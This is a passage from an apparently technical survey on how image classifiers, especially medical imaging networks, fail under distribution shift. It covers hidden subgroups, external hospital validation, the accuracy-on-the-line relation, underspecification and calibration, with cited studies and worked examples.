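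To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates causes the misleading scores, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of each group had pneumonia, but the split between hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
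| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the ordinary test score rose, but the score in Indiana did not rise with it. It is less certain whether the networks got worse in Indiana, because the margins of error there overlap. But the difference between the ordinary and Indiana scores was significant in all four unbalanced groups and close to zero in the balanced one.

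Shortcuts may not explain all of the drop in performance between hospitals in the first table. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images marked pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The same X-ray could therefore get a different label at NIH, which is a concept shift.

### Averages and hidden subgroups

Suppose one group of images makes up 95% of the test set and another makes up the other 5%, and a network labels 98% of the first group correctly but 40% of the second. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1%. If the two groups become equal in size, the average falls to 69%, although the network's accuracy on each group has not changed.

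Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst, is 40% before and after the change. Average accuracy can't fall below this number for any mixture of the same groups, so it is useful when the later mixture is unknown. The limit no longer holds if a new group appears or if the images within a group change.

Measuring worst-group accuracy takes more test images than measuring the average. With 1,000 images, the average of 95.1% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, but the small group contains only 50 of those images, so its accuracy of 40% has a margin of about 14 points. The average also barely changes when accuracy in the small group does. If the small group's accuracy fell from 40% to 20%, the average would drop by one point, which is within its margin of error.

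Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires someone to have identified the groups. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied cases where nobody had. In one, a DenseNet-121 was trained on the NIH X-rays to detect several conditions, including pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air around the lung. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether each test image showed a drain.

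The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, and worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. In an emergency department, where few patients would have a drain yet, its AUC should be closer to 0.77. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that a later study found the same pattern in the NIH images and in CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford Hospital.

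A network can do badly on a hidden subgroup even when it doesn't rely on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, a less common type. By these rates, cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases and more than half of the twelve or so that the network missed. It also found only 90.0% of subtle fractures, though there were just 38 of these.

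Some low subgroup scores reflect bad labels. On a set of limb X-rays, a network had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the joint-disease cases as abnormal, so the network may have learned to ignore a finding that radiologists often left out of their reports.

Hospitals can compare accuracy by age or sex because they record both. A subgroup that no record describes is harder to find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes this point about differences in the image signal. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that clinically important failures don't always match the records developers have.

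Clustering the network's features sometimes reveals the missing groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means to the features of the pneumothorax images and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so a radiologist looking through both would probably notice the difference. On the limb X-rays, however, the two clusters contained similar shares of the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* suggests that clustering can fail because training tends to make networks ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, so their features may not separate images that differ in this way.

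### Hospital tests in 2025 and 2026

Models still often perform worse at new hospitals, but the size of the drop varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from October 2025, covers six studies, all of which found lower performance on outside data. In one, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%, while in another, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, also from 2025, found that every model it tested did worse on outside data, with an average AUC loss of 0.12.

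*NeuroPlast*, published in August 2026, tested two classifiers, without retraining, on images from other countries. One, trained to detect pneumonia from X-rays of children in Guangzhou, fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Its AUC there was still 0.949, which means it ranked the patients well but raised too many false alarms, so a different threshold might recover much of the loss. A skin-lesion classifier trained on images from Vienna fell from 81.7% accuracy to 65.2% in Barcelona, and the share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. Even in Vienna it missed more than half of the melanomas, which its average accuracy did not show.

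Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven convolutional networks on each of four X-ray collections and tested them on all four. A ResNet-50 trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, had an average AUC of 0.873 on new patients from that hospital. Its AUC was 0.841 on images from a hospital in Spain, but only 0.516 on CheXpert and 0.505 on the NIH images, where guessing would give 0.5. No network design was consistently robust, and the drop in performance depended more on the pair of hospitals than on the network. Another recent study of the same hospitals reached a different conclusion.

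Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert and the NIH images. They compared each one, on the same test images, with a network of the same design trained on the test hospital's own data. With larger input images, the AUC of the MIMIC-CXR networks was only 0.009 to 0.027 lower. For example, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained with DINOv3 had an AUC of 0.783 on the NIH images when trained on MIMIC-CXR and 0.793 when trained on NIH data.

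The move from Boston to Stanford or NIH therefore can't by itself explain scores near chance. Rafferty and Rajan trained on about 29,000 images from MIMIC-CXR, compared with 153,000 for Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, who also equalised the contrast of every image. That may have removed some of the differences between hospitals. Neither study tests which of these two factors matters. But an ordinary test would have given little warning of the near-chance results, because the ResNet-50 had one of the better scores in Boston.

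A good result at a new hospital can hide a weak subgroup as well. Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model*, tested a system that detects blood clots in the lungs from CT scans. It combines convolutional networks with transformers and had come second in an international competition. On 1,038 patients from a hospital in Dresden its AUC was 0.94, higher than the 0.89 from its original evaluation. The table breaks down the patients with clots by the largest clot each one had:

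| Location of the largest clot | Patients | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Main arteries of the lung | 136 | 0 |
| Middle-sized branches | 303 | 55 |
| Only the smallest branches | 72 | 45 |

The system missed 62% of the patients with only the smallest clots. The competition had not required entrants to detect such clots, so the system missed them because of what it had learned, not because of the move to Dresden. Doctors disagree about how much these clots matter, but a hospital that wanted to find them would learn little from the 0.94.

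Hahlbohm and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. A loss at a new hospital is therefore likely but not certain. At Dresden, for example, performance did not drop.

### An acceptable score with a poor representation

A network can also miss most of the useful information in its images and still get a respectable score. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, found by imaging the same prostate tissue in two ways. An infrared microscope measured how strongly each point absorbed light in ten bands, which depends on the proteins, fats and other molecules there. The researchers then stained the tissue with the dyes that pathologists normally use and took colour pictures. They cut both sets of images into 9,639 matching tiles, each about a millimetre wide, and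 trained ResNet-50s from scratch to detect tumours.

The network for stained images reached 83.9% accuracy on new patients, and the infrared one reached 76.4%. The infrared images still contained the information needed for higher accuracy. When the researchers used another network to turn them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on those images scored 83.2%.

They then replaced each tile with its average colour or infrared spectrum, which removed all spatial detail, and retrained the networks. The stained-image network lost more than 20%, while the infrared one lost less than half a point. The infrared networks trained with and without spatial detail gave the same answer for 84% of tiles. The original infrared network therefore used little more than the average spectrum, and using that doesn't require a convolutional network.

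Its internal layers fit this description. They were much more alike than those of the stained-image network, as measured by CKA, the layer-similarity measure described earlier, and resetting whole layers to random weights harmed its performance less. The two networks have the same architecture and were trained on images of the same tissue, so the difference must come from the kind of image.

Oh and colleagues attribute the failure to simplicity bias. The average spectrum alone was enough to classify 82.6% of the training tiles, so training did little to make the infrared network learn the shapes of cells and glands. Average colour is much less informative in stained tissue, so the network trained on stained tissue had to learn shapes. The infrared network learned some spatial detail, since it was about five points more accurate on the training tiles than the version without spatial detail,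 but this didn't help on new patients.

The weakness matters most for small tumours. If a tumour covers 5% of a tile, it moves the average spectrum by only 5% of the difference between the tumour and healthy tissue spectra. The infrared network did markedly worse than the stained-image network on tiles with small tumours, but the overall accuracy doesn't show this gap.

Oh and colleagues note that they would have missed the problem if they had tested only the infrared network, because its accuracy was acceptably high. Someone who saw only the 76.4% could easily have concluded that the task was hard. But there were warning signs. About 69% of the tiles contain no tumour, so always answering "no tumour" would score nearly as well. The infrared network's accuracy also fell 11.2 points from training to test tiles, compared with 6.2 for the stained-image network.

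The size of the difference between the two networks is uncertain. The tissue came from only 14 patients, and the margins of error are 5.0 points for the infrared network and 3.9 points for the network trained on stained images. The tumour labels also came from the stained images, which may have favoured the second network.

The study is also more direct evidence of a hidden weakness than of an effect of distribution shift. Oh and colleagues split the data by patient, so the test patients were new, but all the tissue came from the same clinic and microscope. They did not test the infrared network on tissue from anywhere else, so we don't know how much more accuracy it would lose on such tissue.

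## Does a higher test score mean better accuracy on shifted data?

A test score can greatly overestimate a network's accuracy on shifted images and still be useful for choosing between two networks, as long as the better network scores higher. For many shifts, test scores rank networks correctly very reliably. In other cases, networks with equal test scores differ widely in accuracy on shifted images, or the network with the higher score does worse.

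### One line for many models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and older methods such as nearest neighbours. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on shifted ones. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line after a probit transform of both accuracies.

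The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large part of the remaining errors. If Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z, a_P the accuracy on ordinary test images and a_Q the accuracy on shifted ones, the line is

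$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q)=m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P)+c$$

The earlier scores on ImageNet-V2, the copy of the ImageNet test set, illustrate the fit. AlexNet scored 56.5% on the original and 44.0% on the copy, which become 0.16 and −0.15. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% and 67.0% on the same two test sets, which become 0.78 and 0.44. The line through these two points has m = 0.96 and c = −0.31. PNASNet scored 82.9% on the original, which becomes 0.95. The line therefore predicts 0.60 on the copy, or 72.6%, and PNASNet's actual score was 72.2%.

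The table gives R² for some of the shifts, which is the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the copy described earlier | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
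| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, regularisation, training length or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. On another copy of the CIFAR-10 test set, models trained on as little as 1% of the data lay on the same line as the best networks.

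Older theory is much less specific. It gives only an upper limit on the difference between the two accuracies, equal to some measure of distance between the distributions. If that distance were 20 points, a network with 90% accuracy on ordinary images could have anywhere from 70% to 100% on shifted ones.

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple model. Two classes have features that follow bell curves around μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length one is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also adds β times a random direction Δ to μ. The classifier's new accuracy satisfies

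$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero and every linear classifier lies near the same line. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 90% falls to 81.5%, and an accuracy of 95% falls to 87.5%.

Photographs don't follow bell curves like these, but the model's prediction about added noise held up. The noise should preserve the line only if it varies across directions in the same way as the data. R² was 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added equally strong noise in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, and 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images.

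The derivation also holds only if the shift is unrelated to the cues the classifiers use. If many classifiers rely on the background and the shift changes the backgrounds, Δ is no longer random with respect to θ, and the last term can be large.

The clearest exception in the study was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides tested on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on ordinary test images scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's slides. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, but strongly altering the images during training reduced it.

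When models' accuracies on the original test set and on the shifted data do follow a line, that line can also help estimate accuracy on new images that have no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found a similar line for how often pairs of models agree, which can be measured without labels.

### What moves a network off the line?

Because better models usually do better everywhere, a gain on shifted data doesn't show that a method helps specifically with shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a network lies above the line. If β(a) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with ordinary accuracy a, the effective robustness of network f is

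$$\rho(f)=a_Q(f)-\beta\big(a_P(f)\big)$$

Suppose one network scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts shifted accuracies of 66% and 78%, their effective robustness is +9 and −2 points. The second network is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, so effective robustness alone is not a reason to choose a network.

The study found an example of this when it tested networks on short runs of nearly identical video frames, counting only the worst frame in each. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the line. But for ResNet-50s, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points, because it had reduced accuracy on unshifted data so much.

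Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to 78 ordinary ImageNet models, then compared these with 86 models trained by methods meant to increase robustness and 30 trained on more data. Changing the architecture rarely moved a model off the line, and most of the robustness methods helped little on unmodified photographs. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

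Some models trained on more data did lie above the line. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above it, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images were up to 1.5 points above. The gains were much larger on the drawings and sculptures in ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.2 points below the ImageNet-V2 line. Repeatedly halving the ImageNet training set, down to a thirty-second of its original size, lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness.

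CLIP models, which are trained to match 400 million images with their captions, lose about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) looked for the property of CLIP's training that explains the smaller drop. The captions were an obvious candidate, since earlier networks had learned from class labels.

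To test this, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model on the images with this text, and a ResNet-50 classifier on the same images with class labels. On most shifts, both kinds of model followed the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, and neither came close to the original CLIP's robustness.

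They then used a collection of 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They pretrained a transformer on the images alone and turned it into a classifier using 1.7 million of them, which they labelled by searching the captions for class names. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, though it had no language model. The wording of the class descriptions and CLIP's type of loss function did not explain the difference either.

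Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse training distribution causes the robustness. Their experiments are good evidence that the source of the images matters more than the captions. They are weaker evidence for diversity, because the researchers compared whole collections without varying diversity alone. Another possible explanation, as with the distilled ConvNeXts described earlier, is that the training images include pictures like those in the shifted test sets.

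Fine-tuning on a narrower dataset can remove the advantage. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without further training, restricting their answers to the ten classes. These networks lay above the line for models trained on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 lay on it. Even the networks that weren't fine-tuned did worse on the copy than on the original. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from specialising in the training data, and part from the copy being harder for these networks.

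### Equal scores, unequal networks

A line fitted to very different models is little help in predicting how two networks with nearly the same test score will differ on shifted data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. They also fine-tuned BiT, a much larger pretrained ResNet, 30 times with different seeds and ways of setting the initial weights. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets and corruptions at their strongest level.

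| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the ResNet-50s' accuracies on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 should be about 11 points apart. Their ImageNet scores were not a useful guide to which would do badly, because the correlations with accuracy on corrupted images were weak and not statistically significant.

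D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on other data. In that case, a network that avoids a shortcut can score as well as one that uses it, so developers cannot tell them apart by their test scores. If the shortcut raises the test score, however, the best-scoring network has to use it.

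This result is compatible with a very good linear fit. Suppose models have ordinary accuracies spread evenly between 60% and 90%, the line has a slope of one, and shifted accuracy varies around the line from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The line would account for 93% of the variation in shifted accuracy. Among networks whose ordinary accuracy varies by only 0.1 points, it would account for almost none. Test scores can therefore help predict which of two networks will do better on shifted data if the scores are far apart, but not if they are nearly equal.

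The size of the problem also depends on the shift. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and rooms, the ResNet-50s' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. For BiT, ImageNet accuracy was moderately correlated with ObjectNet accuracy (0.47).

D'Amour and colleagues found similar but smaller effects in two medical applications. They fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the seed. The networks' AUCs varied more on a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test set, and the difference was statistically significant even though the new-camera set had only 287 images. The probabilities from two of the networks were similarly reliable on every familiar camera type but clearly differed in reliability on the new one. The performance of ten networks for skin conditions also varied more within some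 skin types than overall, so one network could appear fairer than another even though both came from the same training procedure.

### When the relation turns negative

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten DenseNet-121s trained with different seeds, froze everything below the final classifier, and retrained that classifier for one to ten passes through the data. Repeating this with ten seeds gave 1,000 classifiers.

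In nearly all of the ten networks, longer training slightly raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy in the new hospital. The range of ordinary accuracies was narrow, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features, and these covered a wider range. As their ordinary accuracy increased, accuracy in the new hospital first rose and then fell.

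Earlier comparisons could easily have missed this falling trend. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical band because the classifiers had similar ordinary accuracies but very different accuracies in the new hospital. Studies that discard every network without a top ordinary score can also miss the trend.

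The team also studied five other datasets, using standard methods without the special penalty, and in four of them found negative relations of varying strength between ordinary and shifted accuracy. In one of these four, Waterbirds, ordinary and shifted accuracy peaked at different points in training. Retraining the final classifier on balanced groups, as described earlier, similarly raises worst-group accuracy but lowers average accuracy.

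Teney and colleagues prove that a linear model can show the same effect. For example, suppose a core feature x predicts a number y with an error e of variance 1, so y = x + e. A shortcut s equals y plus separate noise n, which also has variance 1 in the training data. The best prediction from both features is x + ½(s − x), and its error is ½(e − n). The average squared error is then

$$\tfrac14\big(\operatorname{Var}(e)+\operatorname{Var}(n)\big)=\tfrac14(1+1)=0.5$$

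Using x alone gives an error of 1, so the shortcut halves the error on ordinary data. If the variance of n rises to 9 on shifted data, the prediction that uses the shortcut has an error of 2.5, while x alone still gives 1. The shortcut raises the error once the variance of n exceeds 3. With a smaller shift, the model that uses the shortcut has a lower error on both ordinary and shifted data.

The relation between test score and accuracy on shifted data seems to depend on the size of the shift. Teney and colleagues expect the two to rise together under mild shifts such as ImageNet-V2. Under larger shifts, more cues stop working, and the relation can weaken or reverse. In the most extreme cases, no network does well. Teney and colleagues call this ordering informal and say it is hard to estimate how often the relation is negative.

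Besides shortcuts, noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make the relation negative, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They also proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data under these conditions.

### Test scores and unseen classes

The results so far concern classes the network was trained on. Its test score could be a worse guide to how useful its features are for new classes, since training can remove distinctions that the original labels don't need. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* and looked for a better predictor that needs only in-distribution data.

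Researchers trained several convolutional designs on CIFAR-10 with two common algorithms, SGD and AdamW. For each design and algorithm, they used four learning rates, four strengths of weight penalty and three seeds. All the networks labelled more than 99% of their training images correctly and scored between 88% and 95% on the ordinary test. The researchers then froze each network and fitted a linear probe to its penultimate layer to recognise the unseen classes of CIFAR-100.

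The table, from a poster by Chou and colleagues, gives the correlation of each of two measures with the probe's accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 that they lie exactly on a falling one.

| Network | Test accuracy: SGD | Effective dimension: SGD | Test accuracy: AdamW | Effective dimension: AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
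| VGG-19 | −0.96 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | −0.89 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.53 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.24 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Among VGG-19s trained with SGD, networks with higher CIFAR-10 scores almost always had features that were less useful for CIFAR-100. With AdamW, higher scores went with more useful features for every design, so the direction of the relation depended on the training algorithm. Effective dimension correlated positively with the usefulness of the features throughout.

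Effective dimension describes the cloud of points that a class's images form in the penultimate layer. Roughly, it counts the directions in which such clouds vary. A simpler measure of this kind, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ along perpendicular directions:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Four variances of 1 give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give only 1.06, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. Unlike this ratio, effective dimension gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating one class from another.

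The second measure, effective utility, ranges from 0 to 1. It is low when a network has squeezed the images of a class together more than was needed to separate the classes, and it approaches 0 if every class shrinks to a single point.

A low effective dimension makes the training classes easier to separate, so it isn't a fault for the original task, but it becomes a problem when a new task needs the lost variation. A high dimension is not good in itself, since untrained networks have very high dimensions and generalise poorly. The measure is useful only for comparing trained networks with similar test scores.

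Chou and colleagues then tested published networks from the software library PyTorch, which offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 designs. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. When both dimension and utility were clearly higher for one set, they predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They checked the predictions with linear probes on nine datasets, including ones of flowers, cars, food and skin lesions.

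One of the designs is a convolutional network called RegNet_X 1.6GF. Its newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7%, but effective dimension falls from 11.35 to 9.19 and utility from 0.935 to 0.908. The geometry therefore favours the older weights, and these did better on eight of the nine datasets:

| Probe accuracy (%) | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 40.4 | 23.0 |
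| Cars | 54.0 | 40.5 |
| Flowers | 88.3 | 79.2 |
| Skin lesions | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.4 |

The pets were the exception, perhaps because ImageNet already contains many breeds of dog.

Geometry correctly predicted the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues report 37% for ImageNet accuracy, but that figure appears to cover all 20 designs. Based on their results, ImageNet accuracy was correct in only about 40 (32%) of the 126 comparisons where geometry made a prediction. Geometry did better on convolutional networks (80 of 99 correct) than on transformers (12 of 27).

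The 73% is less impressive than the comparison with 37% suggests, because always choosing the older weights, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. Geometry favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 designs. The newer weights may share features of their training that hurt transfer, so the comparisons are not 126 independent tests. The CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence for the geometric measures, because they compare many networks of the same design. Several other measures of compression, including the participation ratio, also predicted transfer much better than ImageNet accuracy did.

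The advantage of the older weights also depends on keeping the network frozen. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on flowers or cars, the two versions ended up about equally accurate, though the older one sometimes learned faster at first.

The ranking of the measures changed when Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks directly on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary test accuracy was then the best predictor, though not for every corruption. A network that has discarded the differences between types of aircraft can still tell an aeroplane from a ship in a foggy image. Low effective dimension is therefore a warning about new classes, but it can't replace the test score for predicting errors on corrupted images of familiar ones.

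## Do confidence scores and novelty detectors warn of the errors?

Test accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show which new predictions are wrong. Two other kinds of score are available for each image, even without its label. Softmax confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class. A novelty detector's score measures how much the image differs from the training data.

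### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. If a network stayed calibrated on shifted images, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, which is why some methods for estimating accuracy without labels start from confidence.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting n predictions into bins by confidence and comparing the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence:

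$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_i)-\text{confidence}(B_i)\big|$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. One bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 54 (90%) are right. The other holds 40 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 20 (50%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence helps find mistakes. A network that gave every image 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. The ECE also depends on the number of bins, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy inflate it when bins contain few images. Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate networks in one family of ResNets had higher or lower ECE depending on the number of bins.

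*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling usually worked well. This method uses the softmax temperature T described earlier, but sets it after training, on held-out images. For scores of 4, 2 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 87% to 67% and leaves the predicted class unchanged.

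Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such corrections still work under distribution shift. They applied 16 kinds of corruption at five severities to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ECE rose with severity. The table gives the median and the upper quartile of the ECE over the 80 corrupted versions of each test set:

| Method | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10: median | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ResNet-50, ImageNet: median | ResNet-50, ImageNet: upper quartile |
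|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error, but on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets it was still at least 0.18. The scaling constant is chosen on ordinary images, so it doesn't correct the additional overconfidence that corruption causes. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks worked better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having more weights.

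### Calibration of newer networks

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that, as image corruption increased, calibration worsened more slowly in vision transformers and another non-convolutional design than in the other families. Larger models also stayed better calibrated under shift. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. After temperature scaling, one ResNet had an expected calibration error of about 0.018 on ordinary images whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

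Unlike the older networks, which are overconfident, some newer ones are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested a ConvNeXt that had 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet but an average confidence of roughly 77%, with an ECE of 0.094. Its ECE fell as corruption became more severe, while the ECEs of a ResNet and two older transformers rose.

In both groups, shift raised confidence relative to accuracy. This makes an overconfident network worse calibrated, but at first it brings an underconfident one closer to the correct level. The ConvNeXt's ECE can therefore fall without its confidence tracking its errors any better. If temperature scaling corrects the underconfidence on ordinary images, the same rise makes the network overconfident under shift. For EVA, a recent transformer, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and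 0.034 at the fifth.

It is also unclear whether convolutional networks or transformers are generally better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated on four medical datasets, but Minderer and colleagues had found the reverse on ImageNet.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 convolutional networks and transformers on eight tasks with natural shifts such as new scanners and new locations. For single networks, the best correction was to add some unrelated pictures of textures when fitting the temperature or a similar adjustment to the confidence scores. This improved calibration on shifted images but often worsened it on ordinary ones. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging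 several networks improved calibration further.

Large changes of style can still make confidence a very poor guide to accuracy. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports expected calibration errors (ECEs) above 0.55 for uncorrected ImageNet networks tested on sketches. The paper's correction often reduced them to below 0.15. *TrustMix* (2026), a correction fitted only to ordinary images, had the lowest or joint-lowest ECE on the most severe corruptions, for both convolutional networks and a transformer. Its results were less consistently good on a second measure, the probability assigned to the correct labels.

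### What softmax confidence leaves out

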